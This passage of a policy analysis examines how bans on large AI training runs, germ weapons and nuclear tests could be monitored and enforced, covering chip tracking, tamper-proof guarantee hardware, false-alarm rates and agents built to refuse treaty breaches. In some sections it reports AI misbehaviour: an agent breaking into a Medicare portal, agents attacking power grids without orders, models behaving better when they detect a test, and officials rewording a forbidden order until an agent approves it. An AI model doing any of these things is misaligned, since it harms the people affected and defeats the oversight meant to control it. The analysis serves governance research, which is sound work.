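Finally, a ban on a changing technology needs regular review, and the usefulness of a review conference depends on its voting rule. At Geneva, procedural disputes prevented members from reviewing how well they were applying the existing convention, according to A News. The superintelligence draft schedules a conference every three years and lets its technical director tighten a compute limit immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, so the United States or China could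 restore the old limit by withholding approval. Because training methods improve every year, the old limit would allow increasingly capable models. The draft could instead make the limit fall by two-thirds a year unless members agreed to keep it, so that a veto would leave the stricter limit in place.

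## What can new monitoring tools detect?

A limit on training AI models does little good if nobody can tell when a developer exceeds it. The largest training runs need so many chips and so much electricity that they are hard to hide, but the hardware for a small one could fit in an ordinary office building. How well a limit works therefore depends a great deal on where governments set it.

### How big is a forbidden training run?

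Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a developer might get 40% of that. At that rate, each chip does about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, and a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. With servers and cooling included, each chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so the site needs about 40 megawatts, roughly the amount 30,000 American homes use.

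| Operations in the run | Chip-days | Chips needed to finish in 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 2.9 million | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 290,000 | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ | 29,000 | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |

Satellites can photograph the large electricity supply and cooling equipment of a 40-megawatt site. But the draft treaty against superintelligence would ban any run above 10²⁴ operations, and 290 chips could do a run that size. At 2025 prices, those chips cost about $9 million, and they fill about 36 servers. Satellites could not detect them inside an office block.

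Better training methods make secret training harder to detect every year. The draft treaty's designers cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given capability falls by two-thirds a year. If that continues, in four years a developer could match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today with about 1.2 × 10²⁴, and would need 360 H100 chips instead of 29,000. The trend may slow, and a secret team would have to learn the new methods, but using chips newer than the H100 would reduce the number needed further.

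A government that keeps its limit fixed will allow more and more capable models, but if it keeps lowering the limit, it will have to find smaller and smaller clusters.

### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think tracking chips would be more reliable than searching satellite pictures for secret data centres. Only a few companies can make the chips, and a developer can spread one training run over several sites. Six buildings with 5,000 H100s each would have enough chips for the 10²⁶ run, and each building would draw only about 7 megawatts.

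Tracking chips would start with records of what the factories made and who bought it. Inspectors would then visit the declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. Governments could start this immediately because it needs no new technology, but they would have to let foreign inspectors in, stop smuggling and find the chips sold before anyone kept a register.

Servers around the world could also estimate a chip's location by timing its replies to their messages. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within five milliseconds of the server's message is at most about 500 kilometres away. The chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key. Anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place, and Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against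 this.

Satellite images are more useful for catching large mistakes in a government's declaration than for checking its details. They can reveal an undeclared data centre, but they can't show whether its computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats images as a supplement to stronger methods.

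### Checking what the chips are doing

A paper that RAND published before formal peer review describes six methods that could each provide evidence of compliance. Three rely on technology: security features inside the chips, devices that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews with staff and ordinary spying.

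The technical methods mostly support compute accounting, in which the owner of a data centre declares what its chips did and a verifier repeats a sample of the work to check that the results match. If the declared work is genuine and fills almost all the chips' time, too little time is left for a secret run.

How much computing verifiers must account for depends on the limit they are checking. Suppose a data centre has 20,000 H100s, which supply 2 million chip-days in 100 days, and verifiers can account for 90% of them. The other 200,000 chip-days aren't nearly enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations, but they are enough for almost seven runs of 10²⁴. The same records could therefore be good evidence that a company stayed under the higher limit without being evidence that it stayed under the lower one.

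Repeating the work also requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak their models. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Measuring power use from outside is less intrusive, but a government could try to disguise a forbidden run as permitted work.

They are more hopeful about a cruder method, restricting the cables that connect chips. When many chips train a model together, they constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust it, whereas a model answering questions needs to send and receive only a little text. Inspectors could let groups of 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but allow only a slow connection to anything outside. The chips could still serve customers but would be very inefficient as part of a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but wouldn't need to read the company's code.

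Security features inside the chips could provide the most detailed monitoring. Companies already use some of them to protect data, but a rival government would have to trust the manufacturer, and owners might have to replace chips that aren't secure enough. External devices could work with existing chips, although the best versions would require some new hardware. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but expect that states could evade the technical methods until engineers make much more progress.

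The proposed monitoring system would oversee thousands of chips running for months, a larger scale than the 290 chips that could break the draft treaty's limit.

Governments might also want to test one another's models. Chips with a protected mode can run only code that both sides have approved, without revealing the model to the tester or the test to the developer. This could show that the tested model is the one the company uses, but current chips may not withstand an attack by a state. The tests are also immature. A verifier might prove that a model scored low on a biology test and still not know whether the model could help someone make a virus.

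### People on the inside

Whistleblower programmes don't depend on any of this technology. Baker and colleagues consider them simple and ready to use, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

A secret is much more likely to be reported when many people know it. If each person independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87% with 200 people but only 18% with 20. Fear can lower everyone's chance of reporting at once, which is why totalitarian governments can keep large secrets, as the Soviet Union did with its germ weapons programme.

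In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedding independent evaluators in AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

An embedded evaluator could detect things that no chip register would, such as dangerous behaviour in an unreleased model. After recording its agent's break-in at the Medicare portal, OpenAI took at least four weeks to tell the Australian government. An evaluator free to report the incident could have shortened that delay.

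The value of these pledges depends largely on whether evaluators are free to report, and on whether the company can choose them, limit what they see or dismiss them. The pledges are voluntary, so they do nothing about a developer that refuses to take part. They provide monitoring rather than verification, because no states have agreed on the procedure. Still, they could give evaluators practice at work that international inspectors might do later.

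### Chips that could refuse

Most of these tools would reveal a violation only after it had started. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider hardware that could also prevent one. Each AI chip would have a small secure computer, called a guarantee processor, inside a tamper-proof case. The processor could prove what the chip had done and stop it from doing something forbidden, such as joining too large a cluster. Opening the case would disable the chip.

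The same device would both verify compliance and enforce the ban. This makes it attractive when no international body can enforce the ban, but so far it is only a proposal. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing chips.

Getting rivals to trust the device may take longer than building it. The Chinese and American governments would each worry that the other's design had a hidden back door. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. One solution is to fit a processor from each side and lock the chip if their outputs differ. A back door in one processor would then be of little use, because using it would lock the chip. Both sides would still have to trust the case, though they could put one case inside another.

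Factories could also cheat, so testers would closely examine about one finished device in every thousand. If a factory sabotaged 1,000 devices, the testers would have a 63% chance of picking at least one. That is useful against secretly training a large model, which takes many sabotaged devices. Smuggling out an existing model might take only one, and the testers would have a 0.1% chance of picking it.

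The same hardware could be used as a weapon if a flaw in the processor let one group of countries restrict another's chips, including those that run its hospitals. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, which would protect against abuse but might let a violator's ally block action. Older chips without the hardware wouldn't be covered, so inspectors would still have to find and register them.

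### An AI system for the germ weapons ban

Chips can be counted, and only very expensive factories can make them. Germs are much harder to track because someone can grow a large quantity from a tiny sample.

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead efforts to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention and would develop an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". This was a surprise, because the United States had rejected a verification protocol in 2001. According to Responsible Statecraft, the Kremlin's spokesman immediately endorsed the proposal. The Nuclear Threat Initiative called the attention to biological weapons timely and mentioned its own use of machine learning against nuclear proliferation. Fluegel urged the convention's members to use the political opening and spend less time on the details.

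The United States gave few details about the system. Zanders, writing in The Trench, notes that the subject took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that the White House published no plan. In October the United States (2025) invited other countries to help develop "a suite of trustworthy 21st century tools" for the convention, but did not say what the tools would be. It submitted no working paper on the system to the convention's meetings that December.

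American officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. The first question on their flyer, the United States' *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), was "What exactly is AI?" The main speaker, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in the convention's reporting forms, notice worrying research, monitor supply chains, investigate outbreaks and screen orders for DNA. He mentioned verification as a possible later use of AI, but didn't connect the two when he returned to verification in his last paragraph. Zanders adds that the speakers avoided a question about how to make sure the AI worked.

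Most of DiNanno's suggestions are sensible, but they would mainly help a government manage biological risks at home. Verification requires an agreed way for countries to check on one another, which the event didn't offer. In March, DiNanno told American senators that he wanted to make the system a reality "in the very near term", but he gave no design then either (DiNanno, 2026, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*).

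### Five working days left

Any international system would probably have to go through the working group that members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up in 2022 to strengthen the treaty. The group decides by consensus and moves slowly, as CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from Geneva, describes. By February 2026 its members had agreed that the convention's next review conference, due in 2027, should set up another working group on compliance and verification, so even if the current group succeeds, its main result on verification will be further talks.

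The members disagree about what those talks should cover. In February the United States wanted the talks to focus on Articles I and II, which forbid making and keeping germ weapons and require states to destroy any they have. Other delegations objected that this would leave out prohibitions such as the one on helping another state get germ weapons. Some also wanted to include the promise of peaceful scientific cooperation.

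At the August session, the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). A government can want better monitoring without wanting a legal duty to accept it, but questioning those words makes the promise to "enforce" the convention harder to interpret. The only working paper on the opening day came from Iran and concerned attacks on peaceful biological facilities.

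By the end of August, delegates had agreed to 93.5% of the text, formally or informally, but agreement on each paragraph is provisional until they accept the whole document. They were still divided over the role of consensus, the powers of the convention's annual meeting and trade restrictions. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

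As of late November 2026, the group had one session left, from 7 to 11 December. Its chairman had asked members to find ways for the 2027 conference to put some decisions into effect immediately. Otherwise, those decisions might have to wait until the next conference, in 2032.

### What could software notice about a secret laboratory?

Even without inspectors, governments can learn something from information that laboratories and suppliers routinely produce. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* proposes using AI to compare scientific papers, patents, budgets, purchases and trade records in many languages. The software would look for changes in a pattern, such as an institute that suddenly stops publishing on a dangerous germ after years of doing so, or starts buying far more equipment than its declared work needs.

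People inferred secret weapons work from gaps in scientific publishing long before AI. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he correctly wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. But scientists also stop publishing because they lose funding, change subjects or start working for a drug company.

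The official reports to the convention also leave large gaps. Members are asked to report on relevant activities every year. According to the 2025 annual report of the convention's support unit, cited in the Georgetown analysis, 113 states submitted reports that year, but 74 of them restricted access, leaving 39 reports public. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* counts 190 members, so the public can read reports from only about one member in five.

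A system that used only public data would monitor most closely the countries that disclose the most. It could flag an American university for buying fermenters while missing a military laboratory that publishes nothing. A government could also feed it false information. Many states would distrust a system run by one country or company, so the Georgetown analysis recommends treating every alarm as a reason to question the accused state rather than as a finding of guilt. That state would see the reasoning behind the alarm and have time to reply in writing.

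Many biologists order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, some of which screen orders for dangerous sequences. These suppliers compare each sequence with a list of known pathogens and toxins, check who the customer is, and hold suspicious orders for a person to review. Screening could stop a private attacker before he had anything to release, and it doesn't depend on a treaty. But companies in the main industry group follow its screening rules voluntarily, and a customer can look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

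The lists also work badly for sequences that nobody has seen before. In October 2025, researchers from Microsoft and several partners reported in *Science* that they had used AI to redesign dangerous proteins, and that some screening software missed many of the new versions. After its suppliers improved the software, it caught about 97% of the versions judged most likely to work. The researchers didn't make the proteins, so it isn't clear how many of the versions it still missed would have been dangerous.

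The Georgetown analysis suggests that AI models trained on DNA could also estimate what an unfamiliar sequence does. This is probably the most useful use of AI in the pathogen case, because a DNA supplier can act on a warning before shipping anything. Such models would reveal much less about a government programme that makes its own DNA.

If a germ has been released, scientists can look for signs of engineering by comparing its genome with those of its natural relatives. These signs include a gene from an unrelated organism or leftovers from a common laboratory technique. AI could speed up the comparison and help trace how the germ spread.

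A clear sign of engineering in a germ's genome would be important evidence, but finding none wouldn't rule out an attack, because a careful engineer may leave no recognisable trace and an attacker can release a natural germ. The genome also can't show whether a release was deliberate or which government was responsible. Scientists had the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 within weeks, but people were still arguing about its origin years later.

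### Five hundred false alarms

Suppose a monitoring system covers 10,000 biological facilities, 5 of which are secretly making weapons. If the system correctly classifies 95% of violators and 95% of innocent facilities, almost all of its alarms would be false, because it would flag about 500 innocent facilities and at most 5 violators.

| | Number of facilities | Alarms | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
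| Making weapons | 5 | About 5 | Probably none |
| Innocent | 9,995 | About 500 | About 9,495 |

The system wrongly flags 5% of the 9,995 innocent facilities, which is about 500. It also flags nearly all the violators, but only about one flag in a hundred is correct. For half the flags to be correct, the system would have to clear about 99.95% of innocent facilities.

The system would still have some value. An investigator who chose a facility at random would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding a violator, compared with about 1 in 100 among the flagged facilities. If investigators ran a second, equally accurate test on only the flagged facilities, about 25 false alarms and 4 or 5 true ones would remain, and they could reasonably investigate those 30 or so sites.

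Using two tests together works only if they are wrong in different cases. If both rely on published papers, both may wrongly flag a laboratory that stopped publishing for a commercial reason. A site visit would be a much better second test than another program that analyzes the same data.

Nobody knows whether the first test would be 95% accurate, either. To measure how often a system catches weapons programmes, its designers need examples of real ones, and there are only a handful, most of which predate modern genetics and online publishing. The designers could test the system on invented programmes, but a real government would probably hide things they hadn't thought of.

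False alarms also help violators. If 500 innocent laboratories trigger the same warning as a secret one, the government running the secret laboratory can correctly say that the system is unreliable. Rivals could choose which alarms to publicise and which to ignore.

The Georgetown analysis proposes a voluntary one-year trial based on reports and public information, with no visits. The organisers would measure whether the reports became more complete and whether governments answered each other's questions. The trial seems worth doing because it would show how many false alarms a real system produces before anyone relied on it. Members would still have no inspector to send if a laboratory triggered an alarm and refused to explain it.

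## What does detection add when nobody can yet punish?

The world already has a system that can detect nuclear tests and raise an alarm, but it can't send inspectors. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, bans every nuclear explosion, however small. The treaty still isn't in force, but its monitoring network has been running for more than twenty years. By contrast, the ban on biological weapons is binding but has no agreed means of verification.

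### A network waiting for its treaty

The nuclear test ban treaty still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs. AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning to US* (2026) lists the holdouts: the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea haven't signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The count was also nine in 2009, according to Scoop's *Initial Findings On The DPRK's Announced Test*. Indonesia has ratified since then, but Russia's revocation brought the count back to nine.

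The treaty's preparatory organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, plans a network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Some stations record ground tremors, some pick up sound in the sea or the air, and some sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. By the end of 2025, 293 stations and 14 laboratories had met the technical standards, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). But much of the equipment is ageing, and member states have frozen the budget for 2026 and 2027.

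The CTBTO's monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017. It was only 60% operational for the first, on 9 October 2006, yet more than 20 seismic stations recorded the explosion, according to the CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*. Tremors alone can't show that an explosion was nuclear, but two weeks later a station in Canada, 7,500 kilometres away, found traces of radioactive xenon, which proved that this one was. In 2013 governments had the seismic data before North Korea announced its test.

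After North Korea's first nuclear test, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions to keep nuclear technology, large weapons and luxury goods out of the country and to allow inspections of its cargo (UN, 2006). But the Council voted five days after the explosion, before anyone had found the xenon, and its resolution referred to North Korea's own "claim" to have tested a weapon. North Korea had also announced the test in advance. The case is therefore weak evidence of how governments would treat data on a state that denied everything.

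The sanctions also failed to stop the tests. When North Korea tested again in May 2009, the UN Security Council (2009) condemned it for violating the 2006 resolution. The Council couldn't accuse North Korea of breaking the test-ban treaty, because the treaty had not entered into force.

Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, makes a broader claim for the system in *Less testing was a choice. So is the future* (2026), noting that states carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before the treaty opened and fewer than a dozen since. The network can't have caused most of that decline, because the Soviet Union and the United States held their last tests in 1990 and 1992. It may have helped governments keep to their decision to stop testing, but that effect is harder to measure.

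### The tremors near Lop Nur

The network has been much less help with an alleged secret test. On 22 June 2020 it recorded two tiny tremors, 12 seconds apart, near Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. In February 2026 American officials accused China of testing a weapon there that day. NDTV's *12 Seconds Apart* reports that DiNanno, the American arms control official, said China had weakened the seismic signal by "decoupling", which usually means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity. China denied the accusation.

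CTBTO (2026) replied that its network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. Both tremors were far weaker, so the network's data alone couldn't show what caused them. Their estimated locations were about 60 kilometres apart, which fits poorly with an American official's description of "a singular explosion", although location estimates for such weak tremors can be very inaccurate. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, considers three possibilities: the explosion was too small for the network to detect, analysts missed it, or it never happened.

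Inspectors on the ground might settle the matter, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. In autumn 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries practised an inspection in Namibia, with planted evidence of an imaginary test. Floyd described the exercise in an interview with a Russian newspaper (Chernenko, in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*). He expects the sensors to keep improving but says they will never detect explosions with yields close to zero, so the treaty will always need other ways to check.

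If governments set a limit on AI training below the smallest run their tools can detect, they could detect large violations but would still argue over whether small ones had occurred.

### When a warning creates a duty

Even without a punishment, a warning can change what the law requires of the government that receives it, because a state's duty under the no-harm rule depends on what it knew or should have known about the danger. Once a government is told that a local company's AI agent is breaking into foreign power stations, it can no longer plead ignorance, and it may be in breach within days if it does not act.

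A government can act on an uncertain warning. If only one alarm in a hundred is correct, it can't reasonably shut down every company that triggers one, but it can ask the company for its logs, which is a small burden compared with even a 1% chance of a deadly blackout. As the evidence gets stronger, due diligence should require the government to do more, up to ordering the company to switch the agent off.

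This gives governments a reason not to look, since a state that monitors its companies closely will receive more warnings and have more chances to neglect one. The law partly addresses this by judging states on what an informed observer would have seen, but a victim may struggle to prove what a government would have found if it had looked. A treaty could close this gap by requiring states to look, for example by having every member collect incident reports from AI developers.

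Sending warnings to everyone at once also helps. The CTBTO gives its members the data from all its stations, including the 32 facilities in Russia, which has kept supplying data since it revoked its ratification. After the 2017 North Korean test, governments got the data immediately and a first automatic analysis about an hour later, according to CTBTO (2017). No government could later claim that it had not been told. A shared register of AI incidents could have the same effect, provided companies and governments reported to it.

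### Keeping evidence for a later court

A court created years after a violation can use the evidence only if someone has kept it, as people have done for crimes in Syria. In 2013 a Syrian military photographer known as Caesar fled with tens of thousands of pictures, many showing people who had died in government custody. German judges later used the pictures in the trial of Anwar Raslan, a Syrian intelligence officer. In 2016 the UN General Assembly created a body to collect evidence of crimes in Syria and prepare files for future trials, though it can't prosecute anyone.

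To show a court that nobody has altered the evidence, investigators keep a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has handled an item and when. The inspectors in Namibia practised this too. For an AI agent's logs, a company could calculate a digital fingerprint of each file and deposit it with an outside body the same day. If anyone later changed even a single character, the file would no longer match its fingerprint. The company could still have falsified the log before depositing the fingerprint, so a court would also want to compare the log with the victim's records.

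Rerunning an AI agent is a poor substitute for a log of what it did. Investigators would need the same version of the model, the same instructions and the same responses from every website it used, and even then it might act differently. Companies also delete old logs to save money or protect privacy, so a ban that a future court is meant to enforce should specify how long companies must keep them.

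The required standard of evidence depends on who is judging. The ICC requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the International Court of Justice expects "fully conclusive" evidence when one state accuses another of something exceptionally grave. A software alarm would satisfy neither. The defence must be able to examine the original data and the method, which is difficult if the finding comes from an AI model whose makers can't explain it. According to Floyd, the CTBTO's analysts use AI to pick out faint signals from background noise, but as a tool under their control. This arrangement also suits courts, because a lawyer can cross-examine an analyst.

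A log can prove that an AI agent shut down a grid, but even with better sensors, an email or a witness will usually be better evidence of what the chief executive knew.

### What does the ICC's record suggest?

In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, Pearce argues that people designing an AI treaty should study the International Criminal Court (ICC) as well as weapons inspectorates, because private companies do most AI development and the ICC already applies international rules to individuals rather than states. He would borrow its principle of complementarity, under which the court takes a case only when national authorities are unwilling or unable to deal with it properly. He would also study its rules on cooperation, since a company, its engineers and its data centre may be in different countries. He warns that without international oversight, a company could break the rules in one country and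 sell the results in another.

Pearce concedes that the ICC is an imperfect fit. It tries people, not companies, and the crimes it tries are far worse than training an AI model that exceeds a limit. He also thinks governments are unlikely to put AI development under an international criminal court. Some kind of penalty system for companies would be a more realistic version of his idea.

The ICC's record shows that late enforcement is possible but unreliable. In October 2025 the court convicted Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a militia leader known as Ali Kushayb, of atrocities in Darfur, Sudan, in 2003 and 2004. It had issued a warrant for him in 2007, but he surrendered only in 2020, after Sudan's government had fallen. The court has sought the arrest of Omar al-Bashir, Sudan's president at the time, since 2009. While he was in office, several member states let him visit without arresting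 him, despite their duty to do so.

As president, Rodrigo Duterte withdrew the Philippines from the court in 2019, but this didn't protect him from charges over killings committed while the country was a member. In March 2025, after his family had fallen out with his successor's, the Philippine police arrested him and sent him to The Hague. In both the Sudanese and the Philippine cases, a change in politics made the trial possible, but only because people had kept the evidence.

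A company might be easier to punish than a president because it has customers and bank accounts in many countries. But its home government may protect it. In 2025 the United States sanctioned the ICC's prosecutor and several judges, partly because the court was investigating Israel, which isn't a member. A court that tried the executives of a leading American AI company could expect similar sanctions.

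There is some evidence that the International Criminal Court deters crime. Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons found in 2016 that governments killed fewer civilians after joining it. States choose whether to join, so the court may not account for the whole decline, but the finding makes it hard to dismiss late enforcement as useless.

### Withholding chips and markets

States and companies can stop dealing with a violator without waiting for a court. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, distinguishes two responses open to a state injured by another state's AI agent. The first is retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act such as breaking off diplomatic relations. The second is a countermeasure, an act that would normally be unlawful, such as imposing sanctions that break a trade agreement.

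These responses require different amounts of proof. A government can generally stop selling advanced chips on mere suspicion if it has never promised to sell them to anyone. But if it suspends a treaty obligation as a countermeasure and the accusation turns out to be false, it has broken the law itself. Better monitoring therefore matters most for countermeasures. A cloud company can usually act on weaker evidence than a government needs for either step, if its contract allows it to suspend a customer.

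Aarne and Petrie, who propose chips that can prove what they have computed, assume that states can deter violations they can detect by threatening retaliation. Deterrence depends on whether anyone retaliates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a violation is worth 10 points to a state, that others have a 50% chance of detecting it, and that they punish only a quarter of the violations they detect. The state then has a 12.5% chance of being punished, so the penalty must exceed 80 points to deter it. That threshold would fall to 40 points if detection became certain, or if detection stayed at 50% and governments punished half of the violations they detected.

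The gas attacks on Ethiopia and Iran showed that a violator is unlikely to be punished if powerful governments want it on their side, even when everyone knows what it did.

Secrecy makes a joint response even harder. Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, said that he had seen "additional data" about the Lop Nur tremors and that they were very unlikely to be anything but an explosion (The Annapurna Express' *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*). If such data come from a secret sensor or a spy, a government may be unable to share them without losing the source. Other governments then have to decide whether to trust its claims. Many remember February 2003, when the American secretary of state told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile germ weapons laboratories, relying mainly on a defector who later admitted that he had lied.

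Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to look for violations and pass what they find to an international body, much as they do with nuclear technology. This works best if the body investigates the tip and gathers its own evidence that it can show to everyone. Without a right to inspect, it may not be able to gather such evidence.

### Does monitoring calm a race?

Detection can also help when nobody is breaking the rules, by showing each government that its rival is complying. Whether this reduces the temptation to race depends on why governments race.

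Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the usual argument for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as capable as the best humans in every field. In their example, two countries get 3 points each if neither races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, so proof that its rival was holding back would only make racing more attractive.

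They reject this picture because racing is dangerous for the winner too. A country in a hurry may lose control of its own system or provoke a war. Suppose these dangers reduce the lone racer's score from 4 to 2.5, a figure invented here. Holding back is then the better choice if the rival also holds back, but racing is better if the rival races. With these numbers, a government should hold back only if it is more than 80% confident that its rival will do the same. Monitoring that raised its confidence from 60% to 90% would change its best choice from racing to holding back.

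So reassurance is useful between governments that fear the technology and each other, but nearly useless against one that simply wants to win. It also depends on detecting the violations people worry about. AP reports that late in 2025, President Trump accused Russia and China of nuclear testing and said he had told the Defense Department to start testing "on an equal basis". Russia replied that it would resume only if the United States did so first. A network that detects every large explosion had not removed suspicions about small ones. On 30 September 2026, the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

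### Harm that outruns the alarm

Legal duties, trials and sanctions all take time. Governments could wait an hour for the first analysis of a nuclear test because they needed it only to decide on a diplomatic response. An AI agent could shut down a power grid in minutes. Detecting the agent after that might shorten the blackout but wouldn't prevent it.

Detection can prevent harm only if it finds a sign that comes early enough. A large training run may last 100 days, which gives inspectors a chance to intervene. Someone making a virus may have to order DNA weeks before releasing anything. An agent that breaks into a grid without orders may give no useful sign, so only a safeguard inside the agent or the grid's own computers would be fast enough to stop it.

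### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes putting the safeguard inside the agent. A state would deploy agents that follow its instructions except where this would violate a designated treaty. The article builds on an earlier proposal for agents that obey national law. In one possible version, the agent would go through roughly these steps before acting:

1. It checks whether its goal or plan might conflict with the treaty.
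2. It finds the relevant provision and works out the plausible interpretations.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other rules of international law or the rulings of a body that the treaty names.
4. It estimates the likelihood of a breach and refuses if this exceeds a level of risk set in advance.

AI agents that refuse to carry out prohibited attacks are appealing when a ban has no enforcer. If an official ordered one to attack a foreign hospital, it would refuse, with no inspector or court involved. Governments might also accept less intrusive inspections if they could trust each other's agents. Less intrusive inspections would help because inspections that expose military secrets have spoiled arms control agreements before.

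The article's strongest argument is that without such agents, governments may lose a check on their conduct that never depended on a treaty, as obedient AI agents replace officials. Soldiers and officials sometimes refuse an unlawful order or tell a journalist about it, partly because they fear prison. An obedient AI agent does not fear prison and is less likely to leak. In experiments the article cites, people who delegated a task found ways to encourage cheating, and machines went along with it much more often than humans did.

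*Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges the technical difficulties. Language models can write convincing legal arguments. In 2025, experimenters anonymously entered some in a leading student competition, where they earned average to superior marks. But the judges found their substantive analysis weak, and small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's answer. An official could exploit this by rewording a forbidden order until an agent approved it. If the agent wrongly approved such an order 3% of the time, an official who tried 50 different wordings would have a 78% chance of at least one approval. This assumes that each attempt was independent, which favors the official.

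The agent's stated reasons may also differ from how it reached its answer. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked models to identify rules of customary law. The models described the correct method, which is to look at what states do and believe, but had relied on a general search that included reports from campaign groups. Models tend to tell users what they want to hear, and some behave better when they recognise a test. An agent could therefore pass every examination and still break the treaty in use. A company or government that trains the agent could also bias its reading of the law.

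The proposal is meant for agents that states deploy, so it offers little against a private person making a virus. It also still needs outside checks, because a government that wanted to break the treaty could use an ordinary agent or route the order through a department that the treaty doesn't cover. Its rivals would need a way to confirm which agents it was running and that nobody had altered them. *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges that even publishing the agents' instructions would not solve this problem.
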